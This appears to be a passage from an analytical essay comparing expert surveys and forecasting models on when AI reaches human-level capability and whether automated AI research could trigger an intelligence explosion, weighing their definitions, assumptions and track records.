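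A change of wording moved the 2024 forecast from 2042 to 2098. That 56-year gap is about three times the 18 years that respondents expected to wait for the first milestone. Neither date is precise enough to plan around, and citing only one misleads readers about what these researchers believe.

### From human level to far beyond it

In AI Impacts' 2022 survey, the median respondent gave a 10 percent chance that machines would be "vastly better than humans at all professions" within two years of the first milestone, and a 60 percent chance within thirty years. Respondents also judged an argument for an intelligence explosion, in which AI does nearly all research and makes technological progress more than ten times faster in under five years. The median respondent gave the argument about an even chance of being broadly correct.

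These answers suggest that researchers doubted a very sudden jump but expected large gains eventually. We can learn little from them about how steeply effort rises, because two respondents could agree on how much effort each gain takes and still disagree about whether two years of progress would make machines "vastly better".

In a more recent poll, which the news site Cybernews conducted in October 2026, 69.6 percent of 103 researchers thought superintelligence would require a technological breakthrough, according to Alliancy's *L'IA menace-t-elle l'humanité ?*. About a quarter thought AI could already improve itself with minimal human help. The sample is too small for either figure to carry much weight.

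### The Forecasting Research Institute's panel

The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys a panel of AI experts. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, the median expert expected AI to be comparable to a "technology of the century" by 2040. This forecast is about AI's effect on society and does not include a date for human-level AI.

The institute often asks panellists to predict what the panel will conclude, so these results also need careful wording. According to a reader's comment on *Introducing LEAP: The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, the institute corrected an earlier report that had presented one such answer as a plain probability. The average expert had predicted that 23 percent of panellists would say that AI progress by 2030 most closely matched a "rapid" scenario. This isn't the same as a 23 percent chance of rapid progress,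 because an expert who was certain that the evidence would be mixed, and would convince about a quarter of the panel, could give the same answer.

### The September 2026 paper on an intelligence explosion

Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, discuss the feedback more directly than any survey. Their 20 co-authors include neural network pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark of Anthropic. They define an intelligence explosion as AI-driven acceleration that compresses years of AI progress into months or less. They conclude that one could happen, but don't estimate its probability.

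Chan and colleagues start by estimating how much research labour AI could supply. OpenAI alone can generate about 10 trillion tokens a day, and AI systems used about 500,000 tokens per task on research tasks with a time limit of one working day. If an AI system as good as an expert cost no more to run than today's systems, OpenAI could run the equivalent of about 20 million researchers. Chan and colleagues think this estimate could be wrong by a factor of ten either way. Even if expert-level AI cost 1,000 times as much to run, the company would have the equivalent of 20,000 researchers, more than the thousands that AI companies employ now.

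That labour would keep accelerating progress only if the returns ratio is above 1. The paper cites estimates by Ho and Whitfill for three areas of AI research, with central values from 1.2 to 1.9. The 90 percent ranges are 0.7 to 2.1, 0.4 to 2.7 and 1.1 to 3.2. The first two include values below 1, at which progress would slow.

Chan and colleagues calculate what the central estimates would mean if AI did all the research and nothing else slowed progress. The efficiency of AI software would first double in 4.5 months, and each later doubling would take 76 percent as long as the one before. After about 17 months, progress would be ten times as fast as today.

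This calculation uses an average value of 1.4 for λ, the exponent on research labour, so doubling the number of researchers makes progress 2.6 times as fast. According to the same paper, however, additional researchers may duplicate each other's work. With the same returns ratio but λ equal to 1, the tenfold speed-up would take about 23 months. The conclusion still holds in that case, but it would fail if the returns ratio were below 1.

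Computing power is the most serious obstacle the paper identifies. If research experiments must grow in proportion to the largest training runs, limited data suggest that better software alone can't produce an explosion. Researchers don't know whether experiments must grow this way. Chan and colleagues also list scarce data, tasks that are hard to automate, and training runs that can take three months or more as obstacles. They think AI's contribution to research is still below the level an explosion would require but probably approaching it.

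### The AI Futures Project

The AI Futures Project, which wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, gives much earlier dates than the surveys. One of its milestones is the "automated coder", an AI so useful that the leading AI company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. In August 2026 the project estimated when the automated coder would arrive from three trends: METR's time horizon, AI companies' revenue, and coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers.

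The simplest version of the uplift method assumes that the gain in speed, which is uplift minus one, doubles at a constant rate. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the forecasters, estimated that AI already made engineers twice as fast, that the gain doubled every five months, and that an automated coder would correspond to an uplift of 20. On these estimates, the gain would rise from 1 to 19 in 4.2 doublings, by about May 2028. Based on a METR study, Kokotajlo treats 1.04 as roughly the lowest plausible value for current uplift. Starting from 1.04, the method gives a date in 2030.

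This trend implies that the effort needed grows polynomially, with a fairly low exponent. A gain that doubles every five months grows about 5.3-fold a year, so if effective compute grows tenfold a year, compute rises as roughly the 1.4 power of the gain.

In November the group moved its forecasts much earlier, mainly because METR had estimated that Anthropic's models were improving almost twice as fast as before. According to Rodriguez in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, METR's best guess was that AI caused about 80 percent of that speed-up. All of the group's forecasters now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows progress, according to the new forecasts quoted by the blogger Zvi in *Quickly, There's No Time*. They give a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI will be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028. One of them, Eli Lifland, had previously put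 his median date for the superhuman researcher at about 2030.

Zvi puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50 percent. He thinks forecasters who changed their minds after METR's report should have done so months earlier, because the AI companies had already described the acceleration.

### Why the dates differ so much

The AI Futures Project's forecasters give roughly even odds that AI will be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028, while AI Impacts' respondents give even odds that machines will be able to do every task by 2042. Some of this difference comes from definitions. The project's milestone requires AI to match top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, while AI Impacts' also includes physical work and requires machines to be cheaper than people.

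Timing also matters, because AI Impacts' respondents answered almost two years before METR's November 2026 report. The AI Futures Project also assumes that development goes as fast as is technically feasible. According to *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, AI Impacts' forecasts assume only that science continues undisrupted, which leaves room for slower progress.

Forecasters seem to disagree about returns mainly because they differ on how much AI speeds up research before it can do all of it. In *AI Futures Model* (2025), the AI Futures Project predicted full coding automation three to five years later than in its previous model, largely because it expected smaller speed-ups before full automation. After METR's estimate suggested that these speed-ups were already large, the project moved its dates earlier again. Chan and colleagues' timetable begins only after full automation,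 so it doesn't help settle this.

The early dates also depend on gains in AI research spreading quickly to other office work, where results often take longer to appear. Lifland acknowledges that the project's model assumes data improve in step with algorithms, and guesses that modelling data separately would lengthen the timelines a little. If feedback from other occupations stays slow, automating all white-collar work could take much longer, even if the forecast for AI researchers is right.

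### How much weight to give them

Even forecasters who expected rapid progress have underestimated recent gains on tests. According to Zvi, Kokotajlo had given only about a 4 percent chance to the kind of speedup in benchmark scores that occurred. AI Impacts' dates for every task moved earlier in each of its last three surveys, by 2, 12 and 5 years. If respondents had fully allowed for the evidence each time, we would expect some revisions in the other direction, though three revisions are too few to prove a bias. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) describes an older survey that had already given even odds of high-level machine intelligence by about 2040 to 2050. That survey used a less demanding definition, so the dates aren't directly comparable.

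Researchers underestimated test scores, but they may not be equally wrong about occupations, where progress is harder to measure and may be slower. The AI Futures Project has also overestimated progress. In August it estimated that AI was progressing at 70 to 90 percent of the pace in *AI 2027*. Using data on work inside OpenAI and Google, Naam argues that the project's forecasts still greatly overstate the length of real research tasks that AI can complete.

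Each source also reflects the views of a particular group. The 2024 AI Impacts survey probably under-represented researchers at the leading AI companies, because those companies now publish less in the conferences and journals that AI Impacts sampled. These researchers may know more about recent progress, but they also have a financial interest in it. A reader of *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (Grace, 2024) objected that researchers who don't worry about AI may have ignored the 2023 survey, which had a 15 percent response rate. The forecasters at the AI Futures Project are a small group who already took rapid progress seriously.

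Their forecasts are still more useful than a bare date for learning about effort, because they include the underlying assumptions. In August all three of their methods gave similar dates for an automated coder, which Kokotajlo took as a reason for more confidence. That agreement is weak evidence, since the same people chose the inputs for each method and admit they may have been subconsciously biased towards their existing views.

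Other researchers can test some of these assumptions before the forecast dates arrive. If Kokotajlo's figures are right, AI should make software engineers at the leading companies about six times as fast by August 2027. Testing this would require controlled experiments, because people judge their own productivity poorly. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, staff using Anthropic's best internal model told METR that it made them about 12 times as productive, while METR estimated that the company's AI progress had sped up only about 1.9-fold. Part of that difference may come from time spent waiting for experiments and training runs, which faster coding doesn't shorten.
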